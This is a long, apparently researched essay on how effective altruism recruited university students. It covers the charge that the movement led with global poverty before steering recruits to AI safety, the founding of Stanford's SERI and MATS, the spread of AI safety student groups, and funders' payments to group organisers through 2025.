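These are recognisable uses of both terms, but a word can acquire a second meaning without anyone planning it. Anyone who agrees that distance is irrelevant has a reason to ask whether time is too, but people can reject the argument from one to the other. *Saving Everyone, Everywhere, Across Space and Time* (34th Street Magazine, 2026) describes one person who does, Brian Berkey, who teaches business ethics at the University of Pennsylvania. Singer's essay gripped him at 18, and he still travels cheaply so that he can donate the savings to people in poverty. He thinks existential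 risks deserve more attention than they used to get, but he doesn't accept the ethics behind longtermism.

Gleiberman's strongest evidence is a set of posts in which people explained why poverty should come first in public:

- In 2011 a leader of Giving What We Can, writing under the name "Utilitymonster", talked to a high-school student about the project that became 80,000 Hours. The student had noticed that it always seemed to talk about lives saved. Utilitymonster replied that this was right for its public face, and that it should "let hardcore members hear about x-risk".
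- In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded an AI safety institute, wrote that the rest of effective altruism mattered to him only because it brought people to "the actual plot". In 2015 he argued that existential risk could not be the movement's public face, because only sending money to Africa was immediately recognisable as good.
- Also in 2015, the blogger Scott Alexander, who supported work on AI risk, agreed that people should be "kind of quiet about it in public-facing spaces".
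- In 2018 Jonas Vollmer said that his fundraising organisation gave priority to the long-term future, but that "it's just much easier to fundraise for poverty charities".

The first of these matters most for recruitment because it concerns an organisation that advises young people on careers, and the person left uninformed could have been the kind of student who was asking. Yudkowsky and Alexander were influential but did not run CEA or its student programmes, and Vollmer was talking about donors.

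Gleiberman's interpretations sometimes go further than the evidence. Oliver Habryka wrote in 2021 that his primary reason for not devoting the whole movement to longtermism was that this would break some "implicit promises" to the outside world. Gleiberman presents this as Habryka's only reason, and as a wish to protect the movement's public image, which is a less honourable motive than wanting to keep a promise.

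The link to the funnel is also partly Gleiberman's own, because CEA's model sorts people by engagement, while Gleiberman's diagram puts poverty at the top and AI at the bottom. In the movement's 2017 survey, new members typically started with poverty and became more interested in other causes later, which gives the diagram some support. However, a funnel can produce this pattern by filtering people as well as by persuading them. If members who care about poverty leave and members who care about AI stay, the long-standing members will favour AI even if nobody has changed their mind. Gleiberman notes that many who resisted the emphasis on AI seem to have drifted away since 2018. To the extent that such departures explain the pattern, recruiting has redirected fewer careers.

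### What the leaders believed

The charge combines claims about the leaders' beliefs, their motives, and the students. The evidence for the claim about beliefs is good. Toby Ord was a researcher at Bostrom's institute when he had the idea for Giving What We Can in 2007. He later recalled that Bostrom had probably introduced him to existential risk on the day they met in 2003. Nick Beckstead, who helped found CEA, was already writing about existential risk when he started the first American chapter of Giving What We Can in 2010. His 2013 dissertation was about the overwhelming importance of shaping the far future.

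MacAskill's case is less clear. He has said that the idea of improving the lives of unknown future people "initially left me cold", and that he came round to longtermism slowly. Yet Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch*, by the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, quotes him as writing in 2012 that existential risk dwarfs global poverty for anyone who takes the arguments seriously, though he added that saving a life in the developing world is still good. He may have thought the argument strong years before he felt moved to act on it, but the early posts make it hard to present existential risk as a late discovery.

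But an early interest in existential risk was not a secret plan. In 2011, members of Giving What We Can pledged their donations to fight poverty in developing countries, and its founders could sincerely recommend this while studying human extinction. Utilitymonster estimated that only 10–15% of Giving What We Can's general membership was heavily interested in existential risk. Gleiberman does not doubt that the people involved believed they were doing good.

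Much of the change was also public. Open Philanthropy made AI safety a priority in 2016, and 80,000 Hours has kept AI and existential risk at the top of its problem list since then. Even Singer's 2015 book on effective altruism ended with a chapter on existential risk, although he treated it as a subject for the more philosophical members. Gleiberman accepts that the agenda was "hidden in plain sight". This openness counts against the accusation of secrecy, but mostly for people who already knew where to look.

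### Why poverty came first

The posts from 2011 to 2018 show that some influential people wanted to lead with poverty because it was easier to present, but not that everyone did or that this was the only reason. Malaria nets are a good first example for teaching as well as marketing, because their costs and benefits are measurable and few people object to the goal.

Members also publicly argued against the practice. In 2017 the blogger Ozy Brennan complained that people who gave only to AI safety were writing introductions based on global poverty, and told them to name the cause they thought best. Jan Kulveit, who joined in 2016, was glad that the core cared about the far future but still felt uneasy about the discrepancy. He compared it, with some exaggeration, to a conspiracy or a church. An anonymous member reported in 2017 that colleagues had said, with a wink, that poverty was just a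 way to get people in the door.

By 2019 the movement had advice on the problem. A guide for conversations, which both Gleiberman and Weiss-Blatt quote, said that poverty and animals are often easier to talk about, but that a person who hears only about these may later "feel misled". It recommended mentioning a wide range of causes, even when most of the conversation is about one. Gleiberman reads this as managing appearances, but someone who simply wanted to be honest could reasonably give the same advice. That the guide addressed the complaint suggests it was common enough to need an answer.

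Gleiberman dates the broad outreach that left some recruits feeling tricked to 2013–2016. The fellowship in its present form spread from 2018, when the main organisations were already open about AI. The charge is therefore strongest for people who came to the movement through its early books and talks, and weaker for students who joined a course with existential risk on the syllabus.

### Whether students were misled

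Weiss-Blatt's conclusion in Techdirt that the founders planned "from day one" to mislead donors and new members goes much further than the evidence. Several members did say in the quoted posts that they felt uncomfortable. In one, from 2020, the former community builder Sam Hilton wrote that his careers coach at 80,000 Hours had seemed to have a hidden agenda to push him towards AI. Others had the opposite experience. One member, Jeremy, came for the charities that GiveWell recommends and took several years to accept longtermism, but "never felt duped", because keeping an open mind about causes had always been part of the appeal.

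A handful of forum posts cannot show how common either experience is. People who felt tricked and left may never have posted, and those who stayed have reasons to describe their own conversion favourably. In a better test, researchers would ask a group's fellows in week 1 what they expected the course to cover and what they thought its organisers wanted from them. They would then ask the same fellows again in week 8 and a year later, including those who had dropped out.

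The published syllabus is a strong defence against the charge that the fellowship hides its subject, but it is less clear about the fellowship's purpose. A student can read that week 6 is about AI without learning that CEA counts the fellowship's graduates as a tier in a funnel, or that its pilot universities have targets for students taking "significant actions". CEA publishes this information, but in posts for people who already follow the movement. The syllabus does disclose that the course ends with career plans, so an attentive student would not be surprised to hear about jobs.

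CEA responds that it promotes principles and leaves the choice of cause to the individual. Its strategy for 2025–26, *Stewardship*, describes a "re-commitment to a principles-first approach". Participants also read *What the program is about*, which tells them that people in effective altruism disagree about how to divide resources between problems, and encourages them to think for themselves.

Gleiberman anticipates this reply, regarding the language of broad principles as ambiguous, and quotes Gregory Lewis, a long-standing member, who wrote in 2018 that the most involved people favour AI because they have "better access to the balance of reason". An organiser who believes this may sincerely tell students to think for themselves and still believe that only those who reach one conclusion have done so. But Gleiberman's theory makes it difficult for CEA to defend itself at all, because talking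 about poverty counts as hiding something and talking about general principles counts as preparing an excuse.

What fellows do after the course would be better evidence than either side's description of it. If the principles leave the choice of cause open, a fair number of fellows should end up in global health or animal welfare, and organisers should be as pleased with them as with those who choose AI. A breakdown of CEA's fifth tier by cause would help, especially if it also showed which causes people favoured before the course.

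### What newcomers heard at Pennsylvania in 2026

A journalist from 34th Street Magazine who attended the first general meeting of Penn's revived group heard a version of the traditional introduction. Hazem Hassan, the group's president, began by saying that people should help as many others as possible and that everyone counts equally. He then compared a guide dog, which cost about $40,000 to train in 2013, with surgery for trachoma, an eye disease, at less than $20 per operation. For the price of one dog, he said, a donor could prevent 2,000 people from going blind. The lesson was that feelings are an unreliable guide to doing good.

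Hassan had planned to become an entrepreneur and donate his income, but was now considering a career in AI safety. He had been particularly struck by a 2025 forecasting study in which even sceptical forecasters gave a 7.6% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, which could mean the death of more than half of humanity or a collapse in average happiness worldwide. When he arrived at Penn, the group was defunct because its former organisers had all graduated or taken leave "to do AI safety".

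The order is the one Gleiberman describes, with health in poor countries first and AI later, but without the secrecy. Hassan discussed his fears about AI with a campus magazine and gave the multiplier argument as a reason for leading a club. Any student who looked up the club could read both statements.

Some newcomers have already met the arguments about AI before they reach university. Evan Osgood, another Penn student, attended the Atlas Fellowship, a summer programme for teenagers that offered scholarships of up to $50,000, and came away convinced that AI alignment was a serious problem. Samuel Ratnam took Non-Trivial, a course for high-school students, and said that its worksheets felt like they "indoctrinate you into an ideology". He later returned as a facilitator and tried to persuade others about AI safety. In a comment on Bluhm's post, a Non-Trivial staff member offered to refer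 consenting alumni to the summer fellowships at their new universities. Global poverty is hardly the bait that draws these students to AI safety, and if they later work in the field, that is little evidence of what the university course achieved.

Crystal Lin, who was co-president of the University of Toronto group, objected to the purpose of recruiting. CEA gave the group grant money and mentors, whom she found "proselytize-y". The club's stated aim was to introduce students to some ideas, but she found this hard to do without also telling them that they should choose careers to match. She left the post because she did not enjoy "how instrumental I felt". Naming AI in the first week would not have solved that problem, and a group that recruits openly for AI safety could face it too.

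## Stanford: from an effective altruism club to AI safety groups

Students at Stanford first recruited in the name of effective altruism and later set up a separate group to recruit directly for AI safety. They also helped to start the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), a university programme that went on to start MATS, one of the main training schemes for AI safety researchers. The present club, Stanford EA, claims in its manifesto that it founded SERI, "incubated" MATS and launched the movement's online courses, and each of these claims is partly true.

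### The club under Jeyapragasan

Kuhan Jeyapragasan came to Stanford in 2015 planning to become a doctor. After a year of doubts about medicine, Jeyapragasan searched online for the most impactful careers and found 80,000 Hours. In a 2022 interview with 80,000 Hours, Jeyapragasan remembered the campus club's discussions as stimulating, but too fast for a newcomer and little help with personal decisions. The club met on Sunday afternoons, and homework was often due on Monday. Jeyapragasan barely took part for about three years.

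In 2019 Jeyapragasan went to a CEA retreat for organisers in place of another member who could not attend. There Jeyapragasan learned of CEA's Community Building Grants and successfully applied for one, which paid for 20 hours a week of work on the club from that September.

The new president wanted the club to reach everyone who might like effective altruism from a one-sentence description. Members sent individual messages and emails. When William MacAskill gave a talk on the same day as a fair for service clubs, they advertised the talk at the fair with flyers and cardboard signs. Meetings became more practical, with sessions on careers and summer plans. Teaching at Stanford starts three weeks later than at most American universities, so several organisers spent those weeks helping groups on other campuses recruit.

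The club's online introductory fellowship had 300 participants in one term during the pandemic. Jeyapragasan thinks the course was "at least somewhat instrumental" in the creation of CEA's online programme. His claim is more modest and more accurate than the manifesto's.

Jeyapragasan came to regret some of this expansion. The club had tried to be a "factory of impact", and its big programmes for beginners took time away from the most committed members, who would probably do most of the good. CEA had warned organisers about the same trade-off in its guide for local groups.

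### A course on human extinction and the start of SERI

Steve Luby, an epidemiologist at Stanford's medical school, had the idea for a course on preventing human extinction. He emailed Paul Edwards, a new Stanford hire he had never met, to ask whether he wanted to teach it. Edwards, who had spent decades studying climate change and the role of computers in nuclear war, agreed immediately. They first taught the course in spring 2019. It covered pandemics, climate change, nuclear war and advanced AI, and had about 100 students in its second year. Jeyapragasan believed that for two years it had the most students of any course in a programme required for all first-year students.

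Edwards expected students to worry about AI that governments and companies were already using for surveillance or in weapons. He found that some were more concerned about a future AI that could destroy humanity, according to a 2023 Washington Post report reprinted by the Anchorage Daily News.

SERI opened in May 2020. The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Existential Risk Initiative tackles global threats* (2020) describes it as an alliance, led by Luby and Edwards, between three academic units and the local effective altruism community. Luby recalled that someone from the club, "maybe Kuhan", had approached the professors, and that Open Philanthropy had contacted him too. The newspaper later corrected its article to say that Jeyapragasan had helped design SERI but had not put the professors in touch with the funder.

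The funding also began with the professors. In December 2019, five months before SERI launched, Open Philanthropy gave Stanford $250,000 for their work on student education. Good Ventures' *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative* lists a two-year grant of $1.5 million in January 2021, and Open Philanthropy later added $630,000, for a total of $2.38 million. EA Forum's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative* lists another $185,000 from two smaller funders by June 2022. The Post reported that Open Philanthropy had awarded the professors more than $1.5 million to launch SERI, but most of it arrived eight months after the launch.

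The club therefore co-founded SERI at most. *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative*, by Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, traces SERI to the professors' collaboration on the course and does not credit the club. That account probably understates the students' role. In 2022 SERI's only full-time employee was Jeyapragasan, who was on Stanford's payroll, and student organisers did most of the remaining work.

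SERI's first large project was a summer programme that paid undergraduates $7,500 each to work on a project of their own. Applicants had to find a mentor and write a proposal. The programme had money for 10 to 20 projects, but demand was far higher. Climate change was the most popular subject. Jeyapragasan's reasoning was that students who had just decided to work on existential risk had no obvious next step, whereas those interested in software engineering could find interview guides, internships and even special schemes for first-years.

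### How MATS grew out of SERI

In late 2021 SERI ran a trial of the ML Alignment Theory Scholars programme, or MATS. Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. The researcher Evan Hubinger mentored all the participants. The founders, Oliver Zhang and Viktor Warlop, had already run hackathons and summer research programmes for SERI, according to the ARM Fund, which helped pay for the second round of MATS.

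Ryan Kidd, who now runs MATS, told the podcast Into AI Safety that the pilot had five participants. The organisers chose all of them from the first AI Safety Fundamentals course, which Cambridge's effective altruism group ran online. The five did about six weeks of part-time reading and then two months of research. Open Philanthropy gave $195,000 for the programme through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, and just over $1 million for the next round.

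Kidd, one of the five, had run a university effective altruism group in Australia for three or four years while finishing a doctorate in physics. He visited the organisers in Berkeley with a list of suggested improvements, and they invited him to help with the next round. Zhang soon left to help found the Center for AI Safety, and Warlop left after one more programme. Kidd and Christian Smith took over. MATS now describes itself as independent.

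The club can claim to have incubated MATS only through SERI. Even then, the participants came through Cambridge, Hubinger taught them and Open Philanthropy funded the program. If each of them claimed MATS as its own achievement, that would be the double counting Sempere warned about.

MATS has since grown from five people to about 120 in each round. According to MATS (2026), it has trained more than 500 researchers, and 80% of those who finished before 2025 work directly on AI safety or security. An earlier survey shows how uncertain such a figure can be. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) reports that 72 people, 46% of the alumni of the first four rounds, answered questions about their careers, and that 78% of them were working on alignment. That is about 56 of roughly 157 alumni, so the true share could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the others worked in the field, to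 90%, if all of them did. Both extremes are unlikely, but people with a job in the field had more reason to reply. An analysis of a 2025 survey by MATS also warns that its respondents were mostly the engaged and successful.

Selective admission makes it even harder to tell what the training added. Kidd said in a talk that one round had accepted 7% of applicants, and that MATS looks for people who already understand the problem. Many of them would presumably have entered the field anyway. The same applies to Kidd, who became interested in AI safety during his doctorate and took the Cambridge course before joining the pilot.

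### Mukobi's plan for a separate group

By 2022 the Stanford club was spending more and more of its time on AI. It invited AI researchers to its Monday dinners, held retreats and ran a reading group. Gabriel Mukobi, in *The Tree of Life* (2022), reported mixed results. Emails about an AI speaker brought in many students the organisers had never met, including some who had heard of the introductory fellowship and decided not to apply. Some committed members became convinced that AI was the most pressing problem but felt unable to do anything about it. Others complained that the club seemed to be only about AI.

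That spring the organisers decided to move the AI activities into a new group, Stanford AI Alignment. Mukobi, a computer science student, was co-president of both. He planned the new group as a tree, drawing heavily on similar work at Georgia Tech and Harvard:

- Soil: reach as many students as possible through mailing lists, other clubs and short talks at the start of professors' classes. Invite them to an hour with free food and books, where they watch an introductory talk, discuss it and can sign up for a reading group.
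- Roots, or "the Funnel": use the reading groups to find out who is interested and suited to the work.
- Trunk, or "the Pipeline": make the promising graduates "Core Members", and help them into jobs with regular one-on-ones, weekly working sessions and invitation-only retreats.
- Branches: keep former members in touch, so that they can mentor students and tell them about jobs.

Mukobi estimated that one organiser could support 16 readers and five core members in ten hours a week. Two reading groups would take four hours, five half-hour meetings would take two and a half, and a weekly event would take the rest. Four organisers could therefore support 64 readers and 20 core members.

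He expected many students to drop out of the reading groups because they did not want to work on AI safety, and he did not want to push them into careers that would not suit them. But he wanted to keep promising students from leaving because they were busy, were bored or felt out of place. Reminders before each meeting would help, as would a shared spreadsheet where everyone could see who had done the reading. Seminars commonly use such methods, but these organisers also hoped to influence the students' choice of career.

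The group planned to measure its success mainly by the number of students it steered into useful alignment careers who would not otherwise have entered them. Mukobi gave no method for estimating this number. He wrote in June 2023 that the first year had been quite successful but had departed significantly from the plan, so the tree is better evidence of what the organisers intended than of what they did.

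### The invitation and the Washington Post's report

In September 2022 Mukobi emailed Stanford's student mailing lists about a student-led seminar on AI safety that counted for course credit. According to the Post, Mukobi promised free bubble tea at a half-hour introduction and warned that failure to give AI human values could lead to human extinction. The email did not mention effective altruism or longtermism.

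This omission differed from the one Gleiberman describes. Students who signed up knew from the first email that the subject was extinction from AI, which is more than many advertisements for introductory fellowships reveal, but the email didn't mention that the group had come out of effective altruism. Mukobi's plan gives a sincere reason for keeping the group separate from the movement: people can work on alignment without accepting effective altruism, and some good candidates dislike it. But a student might reasonably want to know about the connection before joining, particularly if the group will later offer career advice.

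The Post presented the Stanford group as part of a larger effort in which wealthy technology donors recruited elite students to fight rogue AI. It reported that Open Philanthropy alone had spent nearly half a billion dollars on preparing people for this work. The article also described Mukobi's own recruitment. He had cared mainly about farm animals and found it hard to believe that AI could wipe out humanity, but he changed his mind after joining the effective altruism club, as AI systems improved.

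Edwards objected that students were learning about the subject from forum posts, which their authors revised in response to comments. This process seemed to him to replace expert review, and he called it an "alternate universe where the academic world is being cut out". Mukobi planned to "avoid targeted outreach to unaligned AI professors", meaning those who did not share the group's concerns, which gives the criticism some support. Students who hear mostly from people who agree with each other may not learn where specialists disagree. However, Mukobi also hoped that members would publish at mainstream conferences, where outsiders would review their work.

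Edwards said in 2023 that AI would not take over the necessary computers, because too many humans would be involved for another 20 or 30 years. He still thought climate change was the greater danger, but because of ChatGPT and later models he had come to think AI safety deserved some attention. He welcomed a forthcoming course on alignment in the computer science department because a postdoctoral fellow would teach it as "a regular Stanford class". Luby, who was more convinced of the risk, had reordered his lessons on AI to emphasize the imminent risks, and said nobody needed to "drink the EA Kool-Aid" to be worried.

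Timnit Gebru, who used to co-lead Google's work on ethical AI, complained more broadly that "the conversation is just hijacked." She and other critics argued that talk of extinction distracted from harms AI was already causing, such as racial bias in mortgage decisions and the use of artists' work without payment. Mike Levine, a spokesman for the funder Open Philanthropy, replied that problems like algorithmic racism deserve a robust response but have the same root as the larger risks, because in both cases AI systems do not behave as their programmers intended. He said Open Philanthropy had concentrated on the speculative risks because too few others were paying attention to them.

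Levine's answer works for a lender whose software discriminates when the lender doesn't want it to. It works less well for the artists, because a company that trains a model on their pictures without paying intends to do so. The point about neglect was stronger in 2016, when Open Philanthropy made AI risk a priority, than after it had spent hundreds of millions of dollars. Gebru's complaint also assumes that concern about one danger from AI reduces concern about the others, which is hard to test.

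### The reading course and the spread of AI safety groups

Most of the new groups began with the same course. Richard Ngo, a researcher who worked at OpenAI, compiled the curriculum for AGI Safety Fundamentals, later renamed AI Safety Fundamentals. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people at most intellectual work.) In the early version, students read for about two and a half hours a week and met in groups of four to six. Cambridge's effective altruism group and members of SERI who helped it ran the course online for people anywhere. That programme became BlueDot Impact. Student groups could copy the reading list and run the course themselves, so organisers did not need to be experts to start one.

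The version run by MAIA, the student group at MIT, lasts eight weeks and requires no work outside the meetings (*AI Safety Fundamentals*, 2026). It starts with how neural networks learn and how fast AI is improving. Students then study "outer alignment", the problem of giving a system a goal that matches what people want, and "inner alignment", the problem of making sure the system has learned that goal. The course also covers safety techniques and AI policy. It leaves out global poverty and animal welfare, which take up several weeks of an introductory fellowship.

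By mid-2023 the Post counted AI safety groups on about 20 campuses in the United States and Europe, all formed in the previous year and a half. Harvard, MIT, Columbia, Georgia Tech and New York University each had one. At Stanford, 100 students had completed the group's introductory or intermediate discussions.

The most recent count comes from Kairos, which supports these groups and took over their funding from Open Philanthropy in 2025. That autumn, its Pathfinder Fellowship had 65 organisers at 51 universities in 11 countries. There are probably more groups, because the fellowship is selective and some groups operate without it. Chin and Rodskog (2026), in *Help us launch AI safety university groups by referring potential founders*, wrote that dozens of leading universities could sustain a group but still had none. They started a scheme with Kairos to find students who might start one.

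Pathfinder lasts a semester and gives each organiser an experienced mentor. Kairos also pays groups' expenses, such as computing power and pizza. It has expanded beyond student groups since it was founded in mid-2024, and now runs SPAR, a part-time remote research programme, and workshops for students considering careers in AI safety or biosecurity. Kairos had only three staff in January 2026, so it favoured programmes that could take many more people at little extra cost.

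The newer groups can look much like other student clubs. The University of Virginia's group, VAISI, invited students to a meeting with dinner in August 2026 and offered separate introductory courses on AI safety and AI policy. Its home page mentions existential risk and the field's need for researchers and policymakers, but not effective altruism.

### Recruiting for effective altruism or for the risks

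Claire Zabel, who had investigated the Stanford grants for Open Philanthropy, thought recruiters should do more of this. Zabel led the funder's team for growing the longtermist part of the movement, so many organisers had a financial reason to pay attention. *EA and Longtermism* (Zabel, 2023) reproduces a memo from the previous July and presents its argument as a personal hypothesis.

Zabel wrote that many people who worked on existential risk had first accepted effective altruism, then the importance of the far future, and only then the case for working on AI or pandemics. Recruiters kept leading others through the same steps. But Zabel argued that if those recruiters lost their memories and then learned that a catastrophe might be close, they would be unlikely to invent such a roundabout way of finding help. They would tell people that new technology might soon kill them and everyone they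 love, and that trying to prevent this is good and noble. People don't need a theory about future generations to agree with that.

Zabel thought this message had become easier to believe because AI had visibly improved, more credible people had expressed concern, and the COVID-19 pandemic had shown respected institutions coping badly. It also seemed "a bit dicey" in terms of honesty to introduce people to effective altruism while wanting and expecting them to end up in one particular place. Some newcomers felt let down when a movement that looked like an accessible way to be a good person turned out to be partly elitist. Members who worked on global health or animals felt that existential risk was taking over their conferences and damaging their reputations.

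Zabel thought the strongest counterargument was that a surprisingly large share of people working full-time on AI or biological risks had come from effective altruism, and few had come in through existential risk alone. Zabel added that this seemed less true by 2023 than it had in 2022. It was never very strong evidence, because most of the recruiting had used effective altruism. If recruiters spent 19 of every 20 hours on that approach and got 19 of every 20 recruits from it, the two approaches would be equally productive per hour.

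Other objections concerned what recruits would be like later. One commenter, Jelle Donders, argued that people who care about doing the most good will take existential risk seriously as long as the evidence supports it, whereas people recruited only for existential risk have no particular reason to reconsider. OllieBase said that if the movement had fixed its message in the early 2010s as "donate to effective charities" and stopped teaching the principles behind it, it might have taken much longer to notice AI. NickLaing doubted that fear of extinction would inspire lasting devotion, and suggested that someone try it and see.

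In November 2023, Barnes saw the change already under way (*Tom Barnes's Quick takes*, 2023). One sign was the new name of Zabel's team, GCR Capacity Building. Barnes thought that talking about catastrophic risks might attract more resources but weaken the community's standards of reasoning and long-term work unrelated to catastrophes. Zabel had acknowledged a similar problem, that people who cared only about the danger from AI systems would be less useful to effective altruists if the welfare of those systems came to matter more than the danger.

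A club that recruited only for effective altruism would have missed the students who came to hear about AI but skipped the introductory fellowship. A group that recruited only for AI safety might have missed Mukobi, who arrived caring about animals and did not believe the central claim. Recruiting directly for AI safety makes the goal clearer to students and leaves the effective altruism club free to discuss other causes. However, the recruits may never compare AI with those causes, and some may simply enjoy working on AI and end up making it more powerful. Mukobi tried to guard against this by looking for students with "decent levels" of altruism, which brought back part of the filter that the new group was meant to remove.

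Zabel proposed moving a medium-sized share of the effort away from the older approach for a few years, without abandoning it. That was sensible given how little anyone knew. A campus with both kinds of group would be a good place to compare them, if researchers recorded what new members of each planned to do and checked again several years later.

### The effective altruism club after 2025

New students revived Stanford's effective altruism club in 2025, when Stanford was already one of the ten universities in CEA's pilot programme. The club's manifesto uses the name Coefficient Giving, so it dates from November 2025 or later. Its pitch is rather like the direct approach. The club begins with the technologies that people are building "in labs down the road" and warns that this decade may matter more than any before it. Its list of problems starts with AI safety, followed by pandemics and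 other global catastrophic risks, then global health and animal welfare.

The club still describes effective altruism as a question, and promises to put comparing causes before loyalty to any one cause. It also calls its members "proactive pre-professionals" who are preparing for influential positions. A first-year who reads the manifesto will know which problems the club puts first and that it wants to shape careers. Someone who mainly wants to work on malaria may wonder, as some members did in 2022, whether the club has much room for them.

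## Paying group organisers, 2018 to 2025

Until 2018, volunteers ran most effective altruism groups. Funders then began to pay organisers, first a few people working full-time on local groups and later students at more than a hundred universities. In December 2024 the largest funder decided to stop paying undergraduates, although its surveys suggested that the money made them work more.

### Community Building Grants

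In February 2018 the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) began offering grants of $5,000 to $100,000 to people who ran local groups. CEA mainly wanted to help a few promising groups move from volunteers to full-time organisers, according to its *Announcing Effective Altruism Community Building Grants* (2018). By default, a full-time organiser would get $35,000 for a year's living costs and $10,000 for the group's expenses.

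CEA had considered paying organisers before but had held back for three reasons. The movement had been too small for many groups to attract enough regular members. The best organisers could also do a lot of good elsewhere, and CEA did not know whether running a local group was worth their time. People also rarely start a second group where one already exists, so paying the current organiser might keep out a better one later.

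By 2018 the movement had grown, and some groups had impressed CEA. The movement had more money than before but still lacked skilled people, and the grants looked like a way to "turn money into talent". CEA had a weaker answer to the worry that the grants would keep out better organisers. It told grantees that the programme was an experiment, partly to find out whether they should go on organising full-time.

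City and national groups mostly serve adults who have left university, many of whom already know the ideas and want help acting on them. Student groups introduce a new intake to the ideas every year, and can collapse when their organisers graduate, as Penn's did. In *Transitioning the Community Building Grants program*, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) credits city and national groups with helping members find their way around centres of policymaking, supporting hundreds of people in their next steps and helping to start new organisations. CEA tried to write a standard playbook for these groups but failed, because the best ones all worked differently and depended heavily on who led them.

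Money was fairly tight at first. In October 2019 Centre for Effective Altruism's *EA Community Building Grants* (2019) listed these renewals:

| Group | Full-time posts | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Czechia (plus a community space) | 1.9 | 12 months |
| Oxford | 1.6 | 12 months |
| Cambridge | 1.5 | 12 months |
| Geneva | 1 | 6 months |
| Sweden | 0.6 | 3 months |

CEA expected to give new applicants only $50,000 to $100,000 in total for the rest of that year. It had raised slightly less than it hoped, and the results of the first grants had varied so much that it wanted to concentrate on the best.

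By 2021 the Community Building Grants programme, run by the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), funded 16 groups and had been closed to most new applicants since August 2020. CEA then restricted it to the places with the most highly engaged members, to India, and to universities with many influential graduates. A reader of *CEA's Community Building Grants are becoming more targeted* objected that large communities already had capable leaders, and suggested helping places like Seattle, Austin and Warsaw instead. A staff member agreed that such cities might have as much potential, but said about half of the places with the largest communities still had no paid organiser.

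### From a few full-time posts to student stipends

CEA sent the groups it no longer covered to the EA Infrastructure Fund, which pays for projects that support the movement. The fund approved just under 85% of applications from university groups, but stopped taking them in August 2022. It said that it was short of staff, and that student organisers influenced the movement's culture so much that they needed a funder with time to think about strategy. It sent applicants to Open Philanthropy, which was approving about 68% of applications. The fund's managers thought that having a stricter funder was probably right.

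Open Philanthropy had just launched its University Group Organizer Fellowship, a grant for running a student group. It covered groups on effective altruism, AI safety, existential risk, rationality and forecasting at any university worldwide. By the time Bergal and Zabel announced it, they had offered money to 47 of the 78 organisers (60%) they had evaluated directly. They also announced the Century Fellowship, which offered at least $100,000 a year for two years to a few especially promising people early in their careers, including full-time organisers.

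Claire Zabel wanted to make organising an attractive career. Student organisers, often without a manager, had to mentor other students, run large events, handle personal conflicts, and learn difficult subjects well enough to discuss them with very bright people. Zabel had also heard of many promising people who lost interest when a funder offered them low pay, and some of them chose work that seemed less valuable.

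One of Zabel's examples suggests how much the funder valued a good group. Zabel was fairly confident that raising an organiser's pay from $20 to $35 an hour would be worth the money, other risks aside, if it made the group five percentage points more likely to be very strong instead of median. For a student who works ten hours a week for 30 weeks, the rise costs $4,500 a year, so getting one more very strong group would take 20 rises and cost $90,000. If each group had three paid organisers and needed all three rises to get the same five points, the cost would be $270,000. The median group might have less than half as many strong members as a very strong one, so either amount could be reasonable if those members go on to do valuable work. But Zabel did not know whether higher pay would have this effect and called it an experiment worth trying for a few years.

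Zabel also saw that money could attract people who did not share the funder's goals. She thought shared goals mattered in practice, even though in principle "we're funding work, not feelings", because a group's results were hard to measure and organisers who cared about the goals were less likely to leave for a better offer or quietly use the group for something else. Asya Bergal worried more about organisers who were ambitious but poorly informed.

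The announcement also discussed how the pay might look. Zabel thought people would find good pay less odd in an AI safety group than in an effective altruism group, because AI safety is associated with well-paid technology jobs and isn't presented as the best possible use of money. In general, the funder preferred explaining its unusual choices to dropping them for fear of disapproval, though it dropped this one two years later.

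### The spending boom

Pay for organisers was a small part of a much larger rise in spending. CEARCH, a research group within the movement, added up what funders gave to projects that improve the movement's ability to do good:

| Year | Total, excluding FTX |
|---|---|
| 2021 | $109 million |
| 2022 | $193 million |
| 2023 | $117 million |

These totals cover more than recruiting. About three quarters of the money went to training and careers programmes or to a broad category that includes local groups, conferences, student outreach and shared offices. The rest paid for research into which problems deserve priority and for efforts to raise donations. Open Philanthropy gave $299 million of the $419 million, so the rise and fall mostly followed its decisions. Its grants for capacity building on catastrophic risks tripled between 2021 and 2022, then fell in 2023 to twice the 2021 level.

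CEARCH was not convinced that all of this was well spent. It suggested that community building might be less valuable than other work unless organisations could show, with outside checks, that they produced impact as well as engagement. It also thought the movement focused too much on students and young professionals compared with mid-career professionals, who have more expertise.

In April 2022, near the height of the boom, George Rosenfeld published a warning about the movement's spending, *Free-spending EA might be a big problem for optics and epistemics* (Rosenfeld, 2022). He wrote that a few years earlier members had shared an unease about eating in expensive restaurants, but that groups now paid for weekly restaurant dinners and organisers heard that an all-expenses-paid retreat was among the most useful things they could run. Rosenfeld now answered questions about spending, such as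 whether a transatlantic flight to EA Global was a good use of the movement's money, more often than the usual objections to effective altruism itself.

Rosenfeld thought that most of the spending was probably justified, but worried about who it put off. Critics had complained, but so had committed members and a sympathetic student who might otherwise have been more involved. Someone who joined after hearing how cheaply a donor can save a life might leave before learning that the movement had more money than it could spend well. Rosenfeld also worried that generous funding affects what people believe, a concern that came up later at Columbia. The suggested remedies were modest: book flights earlier, use cheaper hotels, publish rough calculations for big expenses such as retreats, and remember that every $5,000 or so could have saved a life.

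Several replies defended the spending. Evan Hubinger, the researcher who mentored the first MATS participants, said that as a newcomer he had doubted people took their ideals seriously because the movement was reluctant to pay for retreats, student groups and salaries, even though the benefits seemed to exceed the costs. Ben West, who had hired for the movement, said candidates asked why such important work didn't pay far above the market rate more often than they asked why it paid so much. Ryan Carey pointed out that a frugal movement selects frugal members, who will underestimate how many outsiders don't care about frugality.

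Benjamin Todd explained the disagreement better than either side had. He argued that frugality had been a hard-to-fake sign of altruism but no longer worked as one. He did not entirely regret this, because frugal groups also saved money in silly ways, such as refusing to pay for a larger table at a student fair when it would bring in more sign-ups. But he thought the movement needed new signs of commitment, and suggested giving away 10% of one's income, which a well-paid person can also do. However, a student who hears that the club president gets a stipend won't know about such a pledge unless the president mentions it.

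### FTX

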